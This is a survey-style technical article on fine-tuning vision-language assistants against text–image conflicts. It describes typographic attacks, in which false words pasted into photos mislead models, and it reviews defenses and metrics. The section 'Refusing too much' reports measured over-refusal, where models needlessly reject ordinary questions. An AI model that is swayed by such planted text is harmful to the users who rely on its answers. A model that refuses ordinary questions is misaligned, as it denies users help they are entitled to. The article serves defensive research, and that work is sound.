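# Fine-tuning vision-language assistants on synthetic text–image conflict data

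## What a text–image conflict is and how fine-tuning changes an assistant

A vision-language assistant is a chat model that takes images and text and answers in text. A text–image conflict arises when the words available to the model support one answer and the picture supports another. For example, a model might be shown a photograph of a computer monitor with "Remote Control" written over it and asked which object is present. The right answer is a monitor, but when Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) gave this case to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open assistant from 2023, in *Read or Ignore?*, it followed the words. Text dominance means following text over visual evidence when the two disagree and the image should decide. When the misleading words are part of the picture, as here, the manipulation is called a typographic attack.

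One remedy is to generate thousands of such pictures and fine-tune the model on them. Whoever adds the wrong word already knows the right answer, so the pictures are easy to label. But people also use assistants to read receipts, forms and road signs, and a model that has learned to ignore all writing will fail at these tasks even if it identifies the monitor correctly.

### How a picture becomes tokens

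Assistants of the LLaVA type consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. In the LLaVA models the encoder is a version of CLIP, an image–text matching model that OpenAI released in 2021. It divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. The encoder's layers mix information between patches, so each patch's vector also holds some information about its surroundings, including any text there.

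The connector, a small network, converts each patch vector into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image tokens and the question tokens as one sequence and produces an answer token by token. No label in that sequence separates the patches that hold writing from the patches that hold scenery, so the model must have learned any distinction it makes between them.

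How well an assistant resists misleading text in an image depends a good deal on its language model as well as its image encoder. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, asking each model to choose between the object and the word. The CLIP encoder from LLaVA picked the object 99% of the time with the writing blanked out, but only 34% of the time with it visible, well below the 50% expected from guessing. With the writing visible, LLaVA assistants built on that encoder reached 58% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 85% with a 34-billion-parameter one. These assistants differ in more than size, so the comparison is rough. Still, the larger one could not have reached 85% if the encoder had discarded the information about the object.

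### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on inputs paired with the desired answer. For an image $v$, a question $q$ and a target answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid v, q, y_{<t}),$$

which means making each token of the target more probable given everything before it. For the monitor, the input is the doctored photograph with the object question (a question about what the picture shows), and the target is "computer monitor".

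The loss depends only on how closely the model's output matches the target, so fine-tuning can lower it by making the model rely more on the shape of the monitor, discount any large word that looks pasted on, or discount writing in general. All three strategies produce the target on the training set, and their outputs differ only on other inputs.

Updating every weight of a model with billions of them takes a lot of memory, so most work in this area uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Where the model has a weight matrix $W$, LoRA uses

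$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. With $r = 16$, the rank that Waseda and colleagues chose, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of 16.8 million weights needs about 131,000 trainable numbers, under 1% of the original. Their whole training run was a single pass over 16,000 examples. A small update isn't necessarily a narrow one, though. The added matrices act on every input, including the receipts and road signs that nobody meant to change.

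SFT needs one good answer per example. Two other methods train the same models and LoRA matrices with a different signal. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, scores several sampled answers against each other.

### Three different conflicts

Text–image conflict refers to at least three situations, though research papers often treat it as one problem. The monitor can illustrate all of them.

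- **In-image text against the scene.** "Remote Control" appears in the picture itself, over the monitor or on a note stuck to it.
- **Side text against the image.** The photograph is clean, but a caption or passage supplied with it describes a remote control on a desk. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, study textual misinformation of this sort.
- **A false premise in the question.** The photograph is clean and has no caption, but the user asks what colour the buttons on the remote control are.

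Misleading text can enter the model by two routes. In-image text passes through the vision encoder as pixels, while side text, such as a caption, goes directly into the language model as tokens, in the same form as the user's instructions. Repairing the encoder therefore can't help with a false caption, even if it works well on sticky notes in the image. Training on overlaid words might also make a model rely less on false captions, but this has to be measured separately.

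The false-premise case also requires a different kind of output. In the first two cases, the model has to pick the answer that the picture supports. In the third, no answer to the question as asked is correct, and the model should point out that there is no remote control. A model could do well on thousands of "which object is present" items and still describe the buttons on a remote control that isn't there.

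### Training fixes for CLIP

The first attempts to train this problem away concerned CLIP on its own, before assistants built on it were common. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that place pictures and sentences in the same vector space. To classify a picture, it compares the image vector $x$ with a text vector $w_i$ for each candidate, such as "a photo of a dog", and assigns

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(w_i, x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(w_j, x)/\tau)},$$

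where $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point the same way and $\tau$ is a learned constant.

In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues described units inside CLIP that respond to both a thing and its written name, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. One unit responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding such strings to the image. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, called these manipulations typographic attacks and noted that photographs of handwriting were often enough to mislead the model. The training data is a likely cause. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) point out in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* that writing on products, signs and labels usually sits next to the thing it names, so reading the label is a good way to identify the object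 in most pictures on the web.

Materzyńska and colleagues tried to remove the information about written words from CLIP's vectors. They learned a matrix that projects each vector into a smaller space, training it to bring the vector of a photograph with a pasted word close to that of the same photograph without the word, and away from that of the word itself. A penalty kept the matrix close to orthogonal to help preserve the other information in the vectors. On 180 photographs of labelled objects, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%. But CLIP's accuracy at matching a picture of an English word to the right string fell from 76% to about 1%, and its accuracy on clean photographs from ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, fell from 56.7% to 50.4%.

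Weight patching came the same year. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with wrong class names added by a program, then blended the old and new weights:

$$\theta_{\text{patch}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a mixing proportion between 0 and 1, chosen on held-out data. On 110 real photographs of objects with notes attached, the accuracy of a large CLIP model rose by 41 points, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. This is an early sign that training on synthetic conflicts can help with real ones, even for object classes missing from the training data. The small ImageNet drop may understate what the model lost, because ImageNet tests object recognition and would hardly reflect a decline in the ability to read text.

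Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, left CLIP's weights alone. They trained a single word vector, which goes in front of the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". One part of the loss rewards correct classification of attacked images. The other keeps the predictions on clean images close to CLIP's original ones. They also compared the three approaches on the same small CLIP model, with these average accuracies in per cent:

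| Method | Clean images | Wrong word added digitally | Wrong word photographed in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| Projection | 49.5 | 37.4 | 63.6 |
| Weight patching | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |

Weight patching does best on digitally added words, the kind it was trained on, but Defense-Prefix, which was trained on the same kind of synthetic image, does better on photographed words. One plausible reason is that Defense-Prefix trains only a single vector, which can memorise much less about how pasted lettering looks than a whole image encoder can. However, every column in the table counts only correct object names, so a method that completely removed the model's ability to read could still rank first.

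In *Textural or Textual*, Wang and Ma (2025) studied where CLIP-like models read words in images. They built a set of word pairs that look different but mean the same, or look alike but differ in meaning, and followed them through the layers. The models handled words as visual texture in most layers, and clear differences in meaning showed up only in the final block. Wang and Ma therefore fine-tuned that block to help the model separate meaningful words from meaningless text patterns, and they report better resistance to typographic attacks. Unlike most of these fixes, theirs tries to sharpen the model's treatment of words, whereas projection tries to erase it.

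Another line of work avoids training. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found a small set of attention heads that carry writing into CLIP's summary of the image, and switched them off. Attention heads are the units that move information between patches. Because this weakens text recognition, they recommend the resulting models for uses where "the risks of text-based manipulation outweigh the utility of text recognition".

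### Why an assistant has to keep reading

That trade-off is often sensible for a classifier. It chooses from the same list of object names for every picture, and no user ever asks it to read a label in the picture. If reading only causes errors on the task, losing the ability to read does not hurt its performance.

Unlike a classifier, an assistant gets a new question each time. Waseda and colleagues also tested questions about what is written in an image. In one example, the correct answer was "iMac", but someone had added the word "dell" to the picture. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA answered "dell". After fine-tuning only on questions about objects in images with misleading words, it answered "computer monitor". It had learned to ignore the text and name the object, even when the question was about the text.

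Some of the CLIP fixes also can't be applied directly to assistants. Defense-Prefix has to be placed before a class name, and an open question doesn't supply one. Projection and *Dyslexify* alter the single vector that summarises the whole image, whereas assistants usually work from all the patch vectors. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by silencing the reading heads for every patch. It reports substantial gains when assistants answer questions about attacked images, but the heads stay silenced whatever the user asks.

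That last limitation comes from the design of LLaVA-type assistants. The encoder processes the picture without access to the question, so it cannot treat the same sign differently when the user wants it read. The language model is the first component to process both the question and the picture. When Waseda and colleagues added LoRA matrices only to LLaVA-1.5-7B's vision encoder, accuracy on attacked object questions rose from 73.7% to 83.8%, but accuracy on ordinary text questions fell from 49.5% to 41.7%. Encoder-only training brought no gain on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a newer assistant. When they instead put the matrices in LLaVA's language model and used the same training mixture of object and text questions, accuracy on attacked object questions reached 97.8%, and accuracy on ordinary text questions stayed about the same, at 50.5%.

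## Deciding what the model should do when text and image disagree

Every conflict example needs a right answer, so whoever builds a training set has to decide beforehand what the model should do with the writing. The rule "trust the image" works for the monitor with "Remote Control" written over it, but fails for other questions about similar pictures. The rule is also ambiguous for in-image text, because the writing is part of the image.

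### Four cases

In the monitor case, the user asks which object is present, and the object's shape is enough to identify it. The model should give the words no weight as evidence about the object, but it can still mention them. "A monitor with 'Remote Control' written across it" would be a good description, though some scoring rules would penalize it. Waseda and colleagues score open-ended object answers by their similarity to the true name minus their similarity to the added word, so repeating the word probably lowers the score. That is reasonable for their question, which asks only for object names, but it would be a poor rule for free descriptions.

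Suppose a photograph shows a stop sign, the word "Go" has been added elsewhere in the picture, and the user asks for the word on the sign. Both words are in the image, so trusting the image doesn't settle the answer. The model has to read both and pick the one the question is about. Waseda and colleagues built distractors of this kind by having a language model write short phrases that fit the question but contradict the right answer. They placed the phrases away from the relevant text so that a person could still answer. Before any fine-tuning, these distractors lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on text questions by about 4 points, whereas false labels lowered its score on multiple-choice object questions by about 20. Surrounding context can also mislead a model. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) tests text recognition on 781 images where it does so, and counts the string as printed as the right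 answer.

A harder case is a photograph of a glass jar of white powder labelled "sugar", where the user asks what is in the jar. This is an object question, like the one about the monitor, but sugar and salt look much the same in a photograph, so the label is the best evidence. The model should read it and answer "sugar, according to the label". A model that has learned to ignore writing in the image for all object questions will answer "white powder", or guess.

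People need answers that use the text in an image. *ROSA* (2025), which draws on interviews with eight blind and partially sighted people, notes that packages and containers often carry text that identifies them, while many essential objects have no Braille label. In *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of product captions, the correct description of one carton is vanilla almond milk from the brand O Organics, and the name, brand and flavour are all printed on the package. One model in the study described a can of sloppy joe sauce as Campbell's condensed tomato soup.

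The jar and the monitor differ in how strong the other evidence in the picture is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the label "sugar" is 20 times as common on jars of sugar as on jars of salt, and that the powder looks the same either way. Even odds then become 20 to 1 for sugar. Suppose also that the words "Remote Control" are 20 times as common on remote controls as on monitors, but a shape like this one is 1,000 times as common among monitors. Even odds then become 50 to 1 for the monitor. By this calculation, the model should follow the label on the jar and overrule the one on the monitor. It should also overrule a "sugar" label on a jar of coffee beans. An attacker can still put a false label on a jar of salt, and training can't teach a model to detect that from the photograph alone, which is a good reason to include "according to the label" in the target answer.

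With side text, the application often determines which source should take priority. *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of diagnosis, where the medical image is the primary evidence and the patient's metadata shouldn't override it. For a question about the patient's date of birth, the metadata should presumably take priority.

Finally, sometimes neither source supports an answer. For example, the user may ask for the sugar's expiry date when neither the label nor the accompanying description gives one. The model should then abstain by telling the user that it can't determine the date. Such questions are fairly common in practice. *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (2024) reports that researchers sorted the questions blind people sent to VizWiz, an app that connected them to sighted helpers, into four groups: identification,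 description, reading and unanswerable questions. *CARGO-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also makes abstention the target when the image and text are both wrong.

Abstaining is different from reporting a conflict. If the text of a geometry problem gives a side as 5 cm and the figure marks it as 7 cm, the model has plenty of evidence but no good reason to prefer either number, so it should point out the mismatch. *MMPCBench* (2026) defines its cross-modal contradictions as conflicts over something needed for the solution that can't be resolved by ignoring either the text or the image. The model should also report the conflict in the false-premise question about the remote control's buttons, because saying only "I can't tell" would leave the user's false belief in place.

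Most untrained models hardly ever report conflicts. In *CLASH* (2025), which counts "conflict" as the right answer when image and text contradict each other, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave that answer 0.1% of the time and Qwen2-VL-7B 1.3%. InstructBLIP, an older model, gave it 64% of the time. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) instead measures a conflict detection rate, the share of free-form answers that mention the conflict.

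### Refusing too much

Training a model to object may also make it object to ordinary questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CAER*, argue that current models "either follow misleading textual assumptions or rely on unnecessary refusal behaviors". They tested six open models on pairs of questions about the same image, one with a false premise and one with a true premise. Their measures include the evasion rate, which is the share of false-premise questions that a model declines or answers with something irrelevant, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of ordinary questions that it needlessly rejects.

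Their own figures support the first half of the diagnosis, that models accept false premises, much better than the second, that they refuse needlessly. Before training, the six models accepted the false premise in 33% to 74% of cases. Their over-refusal rates ranged from 0.5% to 5.7%, with only one above 1.3%, so needless refusal was a minor problem for these models.

Training a model to correct false premises may make it less accurate on ordinary questions. CAER adds a small network that estimates whether the question conflicts with the image and then selects one of two learned prefixes, one for supported questions and one for questions that need correcting. With CAER, Qwen3.5-9B corrected 81% of false premises, up from 62%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 74.3% to 55.9%. Plain LoRA fine-tuning did better on both measures, correcting 86% of false premises and answering 65.5%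 of ordinary questions accurately. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell for all six models under both methods.

Liu and colleagues blame CAER's losses mainly on imperfect conflict labels, which can send an ordinary question to the correcting prefix. They don't report over-refusal rates after training, so it is unclear how many of the lost answers were refusals, "corrections" of true premises, or other errors. It seems a mistake to treat ordinary questions as filler in a conflict dataset, because the model needs them to learn when there is nothing to object to.

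### What the measures hide

Suppose a model answers 100 questions for which a caption and a picture support different answers. It gives the caption's answer 60 times, the picture's answer 20 times and something else 20 times. The most common summary is the text preference ratio, from Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\text{text answers}}{\text{text answers} + \text{image answers}} = \frac{60}{60 + 20} = 0.75.$$

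The ratio counts only text and image answers, so it leaves out the other 20. A model with 6 text answers, 2 image answers and 92 abstentions would also score 0.75, though it would be very different to use. The ratio doesn't measure correctness either. Deng and colleagues ask each question three times, with the image alone, with the text alone and with both, and keep only the items on which the model's first two answers differ, so each model has its own set of items. The "image answer" is whatever the model answered from the image alone, right or wrong.

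Normalized accuracy asks how much performance survives the false text:

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy with corrupted text}}{\text{accuracy without added text}}.$$

The two measures can rank models differently. These are results from Deng and colleagues on questions about everyday photographs, in per cent:

| Model | No added text | Corrupted text | Normalized accuracy | TPR |
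|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 59.4 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 73.8 | 52.4 |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 101.9 | 9.6 |

Qwen2-VL-7B's TPR makes it look less text-dominant than GPT-4o mini, but it lost far more accuracy when the text was corrupted. This is most likely because many of its answers matched neither the text nor the image, and TPR doesn't count those. Claude Sonnet scored slightly higher with false text than with none, so the no-text score used as the denominator is not an upper limit on accuracy.

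Dividing by the base accuracy can also make a weak model look better than it is. On mathematical questions with figures, Molmo-7B kept 73% of its accuracy and GPT-4o kept 70%, but GPT-4o answered more questions correctly with the false text present, 41% compared with 33%. Because every added text in this measure is false, a model that rejected all text would do very well. Deng and colleagues guard against this by also testing with descriptions that match the picture.

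The Visual Robustness Score in *V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) also takes into account answers that match neither the picture nor the caption. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and resistance, where resistance is the share of answers that avoid the misleading text's answer. If the picture's answer is correct, the model in the example has an accuracy of 0.2, a resistance of 0.4 and a score of 0.27. If its 20 other answers had also followed the caption, the score would be 0.20. The score still doesn't distinguish an honest abstention from a random mistake.

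Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, use a normalized image-over-text gap. They first compute an external-source following rate (EFR), the share of items on which three sampled answers all match the answer that a source supports. Then, with one rate for the image and one for the text,

$$G = 100 \times \frac{\text{EFR}_I - \text{EFR}_T}{\text{EFR}_I + \text{EFR}_T}.$$

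A value of +100 means the model followed only images, and −100 means it followed only text. If we counted single answers instead of triples, the model in the example would score $100 \times (20-60)/80 = -50$. For the same counts, $G = 100(1 - 2\,\text{TPR})$, so $G$ is TPR on a different scale and leaves out the same 20 answers.

A gap of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model is behaving well. In Lee and colleagues' two-source test, the model has learned the true answer in training and receives two false passages, one as text and one as an image, that support different wrong answers. The gap is zero if the model follows each passage half the time and gets every question wrong, but it is also zero if the model follows each passage 1% of the time, in which case it could be right on the other 98%. GPT-5.4 had a gap of only 1.8 in one condition, yet the published figures imply that it consistently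 followed one of the two false passages on about four items in ten. Lee and colleagues warn that a gap near zero doesn't guarantee good use of evidence, which matters for judging their attempts to reduce the gap by fine-tuning.

### Is text dominance a stable trait?

Deng and colleagues tested ten assistants of the 2024 generation and seemed to find something like a fixed lean towards text in each model, which they described as "blind faith in text". On photographs, the text preference ratio was 86% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 83% for Claude Haiku, even though the prompt warned that the text might contain errors. A fixed lean would be convenient because training could then push it back by the right amount.

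Lee and colleagues challenge that view. They gave 13 models the same passage either as text or as a rendered image, and in a second experiment gave them two conflicting passages, one in each form. With a single passage, most models were slightly more likely to follow it as an image. With two passages, the order had a large effect. InternVL3-38B had a gap of −21 when the image came first and +85 when the text came first.

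On the first of the two datasets, changing the order of the passages reversed which modality 8 of the 13 models favoured, and 7 of those 8 favoured whichever passage came last. On the second dataset, it reversed the preference of 6 models. OmniVinci, an open model that also takes audio, swung from −65 to +87 on the first dataset and stayed within one point of zero on the second. Lee and colleagues suspect the gaps are smaller on the second dataset because its conflicting passages are identical except for the answer, whereas those in the first were written separately. They conclude that modality preference is "an artifact of the evaluation setup" rather than a fixed property of the model.

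That goes further than their evidence. Their images are pictures of printed passages, so they compared text with text shown as an image. Deng and colleagues used photographs, documents, mathematical figures and, for nearly half of their questions, screenshots of websites. Tests on printed passages can't show whether a caption overrides the visible shape of a monitor, and Lee and colleagues list the absence of photographs and charts among their limitations. Their two LLaVA models also favoured text in every condition, on both datasets and in both orders, which looks like a fairly stable trait.

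The *Words or Vision* results also vary. Claude Haiku's text preference was 83% on photographs but 6% when the task was to identify a website's brand from its screenshot and HTML. Deng and colleagues tested the effect of order in only one model, Phi3.5, where putting the text first increased text-following, the opposite of the usual pattern in the newer study. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) found that preferences varied across ten models that can take text, images and audio, with no general lean towards text.

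*When Modalities Conflict* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings, by separating a model's inherent preference from how uncertain it is about each source in a given case. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, turn a similar idea into a formula. It is the jar calculation in logarithms, so that one adds evidence instead of multiplying odds:

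$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0.$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds that the model gives the text's answer rather than the image's, and $\pi_0$ is the same quantity when the model is given only the question. $e_T$ and $e_V$ measure how far each source shifts the log-odds when the model gets that source alone, and $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ set how much each source counts when it gets both. Barua and colleagues blurred images and scrambled passages by varying amounts, fitted the two weights on cases with at most one damaged source, and used them to predict cases in which both were damaged. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for a fourth. The same weights worked nearly as well when they blacked out parts of the image and made the passages less relevant.

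With undamaged inputs, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the visual evidence. This is partly by design, because the passages state an answer outright while the model has to work out the image's answer. On one set of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text only about two-thirds the weight of vision, but it usually followed the text because the text evidence was 2.9 times as strong. On documents, where the page is highly informative, it leaned slightly towards the image. A high text preference ratio may therefore mean that the text was easier to use, rather than that the model trusts text too much.

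The formula has no term for order, so it can't explain the reversals that Lee and colleagues found, but it may help explain LLaVA's results. When Lee and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL its rendered passages in LLaVA's format, as views of 336 by 336 pixels, its gap in the single-passage test moved from +10 to −37, close to LLaVA's −35. Plausibly, the small print became hard to read, so the image supplied weaker evidence. Preprocessing can't be the full explanation, because resizing images by Qwen's rule barely changed LLaVA's gap.

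The evidence best supports the view that how much weight a model gives to text and vision is fairly stable for a given kind of task, while the preference we observe depends heavily on how legible each source is. How often a model follows the text in one test is therefore a poor guide to how often it will in another, and a poor training target. Pan and colleagues tested Qwen3 on images paired with false descriptions, blurring the images step by step. At the heaviest blur, the model could still answer 65% of the questions from the image alone, down from 85%. But with the false description present, it gave the image's answer only 3% of the time, down from 47%. Some shift towards the text is sensible when the image becomes less informative, but a shift that large discards visual evidence the model can still use.

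## Trying prompts and image editing before training

Fine-tuning takes data, a GPU and access to the model's weights, so it makes sense to first try methods that leave the weights unchanged and instead alter the instructions, the image or the model's internal activations. Several of these methods recover much of the accuracy lost to misleading text, but they usually make the model somewhat worse at reading.

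### Telling the model to look

The simplest fix to try is adding a sentence to the prompt that tells the model to focus on the image. When Deng and colleagues did this with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, its accuracy when the accompanying text was corrupted rose only from 28.7% to 34.3%.

Newer models can gain much more from firm wording. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested six models on 499 AI-generated pictures of scenes that defy common sense, each paired with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect to see. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% with the standard prompt, which already included an instruction to prioritize the image. A firmer version of that instruction raised its score to 50.5% but lowered Qwen3-Instruct's from 77.8% to 76.0%.

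Withholding the side text until a second call worked even better for GPT-5.1, which scored 84.2%. In the first call, the model gets the picture and the question and describes what it sees. In the second, it gets this description, the question and the side text, but no picture, with instructions to prefer the description when the description is confident and contradicts the text. When Lai and Huang ran both calls with the side text visible from the start, GPT-5.1 scored 63.7%, which suggests that much of the gain came from splitting the task in two and the rest from hiding the text.

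I would be surprised if most applications saw gains this large.

GPT-5.1 scored only 17.8% on this set even with a true sentence beside the picture, so false text can't be the only reason for its low scores. When GPT-4o rewrote the false sentences for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 started from 68.0%, and the other three models in that test did best with the picture and text together. Hiding the text also lowered Qwen3-Instruct's score on the main set, from 77.8% to 68.0%.

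An application can't hold back text that is part of an image the way it can hold back a caption. The closest equivalent is to make the model describe the scene before it answers.

### Describe, then answer

Cheng and colleagues proposed such a prompt in 2024, and Waseda and colleagues reproduced it. The first stage asks for a detailed description of colours, shapes, composition and other visual features that bear on the question. The second stage repeats the question and asks the model to answer it from that description. The prompt steers the model away from writing by asking only about visual features, without ever mentioning writing. The extra stage roughly doubles inference time.

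Waseda and colleagues tested the prompt on RIO-Bench, their set of object and text questions about the same photographs. These are accuracies in per cent without and with the prompt, using multiple-choice object questions:

| Model | Attacked object questions | Clean text questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7 → 71.4 | 49.5 → 46.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.3 → 78.7 | 54.5 → 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.9 → 76.1 | 84.6 → 71.4 |
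| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.4 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 72.1 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 59.2 → 73.8 | 65.5 → 70.0 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 51.3 → 57.6 | 72.3 → 71.1 |

The prompt recovered about a third of the accuracy that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had lost to the false labels, measured against its 96.9% on clean object questions. But it also lowered the model's accuracy on clean text questions by 13 points. Qwen3-VL-8B lost accuracy on both kinds of question, so a prompt that helps one model may not help its successor.

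Scores fell more on documents than on street scenes, because a description of colours and composition is little help in answering a question about, for example, an invoice total. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 94.4% to 56.7% on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, and from 83.0% to 56.7% on charts. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B was the only model that read photographs better with the prompt, but its average over four sets of diagrams, charts, documents and infographics fell from 53.6% to 39.4%.

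An application could in principle avoid much of this loss by using the prompt only for questions about objects and sending questions about text straight to the model. Waseda and colleagues used the same prompt for every question. However, the application would need a reliable way to tell the two kinds of question apart, and many real questions, such as the one about the jar labelled "sugar", depend on both the object and the writing.

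### Asking for balance

Another idea is to add a system prompt that tells models to consider textual and visual evidence jointly. Lee and colleagues tried this and measured the image-over-text gap again on their pairs of conflicting passages. A gap of zero means balance between the two.

| Model | Image first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.8 → 71.3 | 63.4 → 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69.0 → −17.5 | 73.8 → 45.7 |

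The prompt moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B towards balance and GPT-5.4 away from it, in both orders. Prompts that told the model to focus on one source had similarly unstable effects. GPT-5.4 may have moved away from balance because the mention of visual evidence cued it to favour the image, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Replacing the words in the picture

If a prompt can't stop the model from using a misleading word, a program can change the word in the picture before the model answers. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) began by testing which changes improve accuracy. On 600 pictures with misleading words added, two models averaged 57% accuracy. Blurring, fading, tilting or shrinking the words, or changing their font, raised this to 65%. Removing the words or changing their meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% the models scored on the original pictures.

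Deleting all writing would be the easy solution, but it would also delete whatever the user wants read. QuISE tries to avoid this with two different replacements:

1. The model lists the text it can read in the picture, and a separate text-recognition program finds where each piece is.
2. The model picks out the pieces that might influence its answer to the current question. If there are none, QuISE keeps the original answer.
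3. An inpainting program removes those pieces. The model then checks candidate words from a fixed list and accepts only words that have nothing to do with the question or the remaining picture.
4. An editing program writes one accepted word into the first copy of the picture and a different one into the second.
5. The model answers the question for both copies. If the two answers are valid and agree, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the model's answer to the original picture.

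For the monitor with "Remote Control" written over it, one copy might have "justice" in place of those words and the other "theory". If the user asks which object is present, the model should say "monitor" for both copies, and QuISE accepts the answer. If the user asks what the writing says, the model should read "justice" from one copy and "theory" from the other. Because these answers differ, QuISE uses the original picture, where the model can read the real words.

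Lu and colleagues report two rates. The recovery rate covers the errors that an attack caused:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{items right when clean, wrong when attacked, right with QuISE}}{\text{items right when clean, wrong when attacked}}.$$

The harm rate is the share of attacked pictures that the model answers correctly without QuISE but incorrectly with it. Across four models and 8,558 attacked pictures, QuISE had a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1%. A prompt that asks the model to inspect the picture for suspicious text or logos before answering had a recovery rate of 18.8% to 29.2% and a harm rate of 2.3% to 13.0%.

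The accuracy gain depends on the attack. Qwen2.5-VL-7B already scored 89.7% on real photographs with sticky notes, and QuISE raised that to 98.6%. On a harder set, where a vision-language model wrote the misleading text, the score rose from 17.1% to 63.7%. The harder set makes up more than half of the test pictures, so it accounts for most of the overall rise from 46.8% to 78.0%.

The low harm rate covers only attacked pictures, so it doesn't show whether the model can still read ordinary text. Lu and colleagues measured reading separately, on 1,000 questions about text in clean photographs, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 80.5% of its original score. The original answer is restored whenever the two edited copies produce different answers, so the loss must come from questions where both copies led the model to the same worse answer. For example, a model asked for the brand on a red can might guess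 "Coca-Cola" twice once the real name is gone. With only one edited copy and no comparison, the model kept just 40.5% of its score. Requiring three copies to agree let it keep 83.2%, but this took another edit and slightly lowered the recovery rate.

QuISE lowers the model's reading score by about the same proportion as describe-then-answer, which left the same model with 84% of its score on clean text questions in Waseda and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ. QuISE is also slow because, when it finds influential text, it needs about six calls to the model as well as the recognition, inpainting and editing programs.

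### Changing the model's internal activations

Interventions inside the model add almost no time per answer and work well on CLIP classifiers. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe and colleagues switch off the attention heads that carry information about writing. This improved accuracy by up to 22% on a version of ImageNet-100 with added words and lowered it by less than 1% on the ordinary version.

Liu and colleagues' training-free concept localization method finds text-reading attention heads without labelled examples. It samples random directions in each head's output and measures how strongly image patches containing writing activate them. Heads that score well above their layer's average count as text-reading heads. The search takes under a minute on one GPU. On one test of attacked images, silencing these heads raised a large CLIP model's score from 53.4% to 76.2%.

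The gains nearly disappear in full assistants. Across seven assistants on RIO-Bench, the average improvement on attacked object questions ranged from 0.01 to 1.73 points, though Liu and colleagues call their results substantial. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, went from 70.1% to 71.7%. This is probably because the language model still receives enough information about the words from the remaining heads. The small gains also fit the earlier finding that training only the vision encoder did not help Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

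A follow-up from the same group supports this less favorable reading. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) learn a dictionary of features for each head and use it to pick the heads that respond to writing. On Gemma-3 12B, silencing these heads raised accuracy on the easiest attacks from 50.7% to 51.7%, but silencing the same number of random heads raised it to 51.8%. Silencing the chosen heads worked visibly better than silencing random ones only on the hardest attacks, where accuracy was 46.9% versus 46.0%. On InternVL3.5-8B, silencing heads had almost no effect.

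The same work adds a gate that silences a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free pictures. This protects the model's performance on pictures without writing, but not its ability to read, because a shop sign that the user wants read can trigger the gate just as a false label can. Liu and colleagues leave the effect on reading for future work, which is a serious omission because the method silences the heads the model uses to read.

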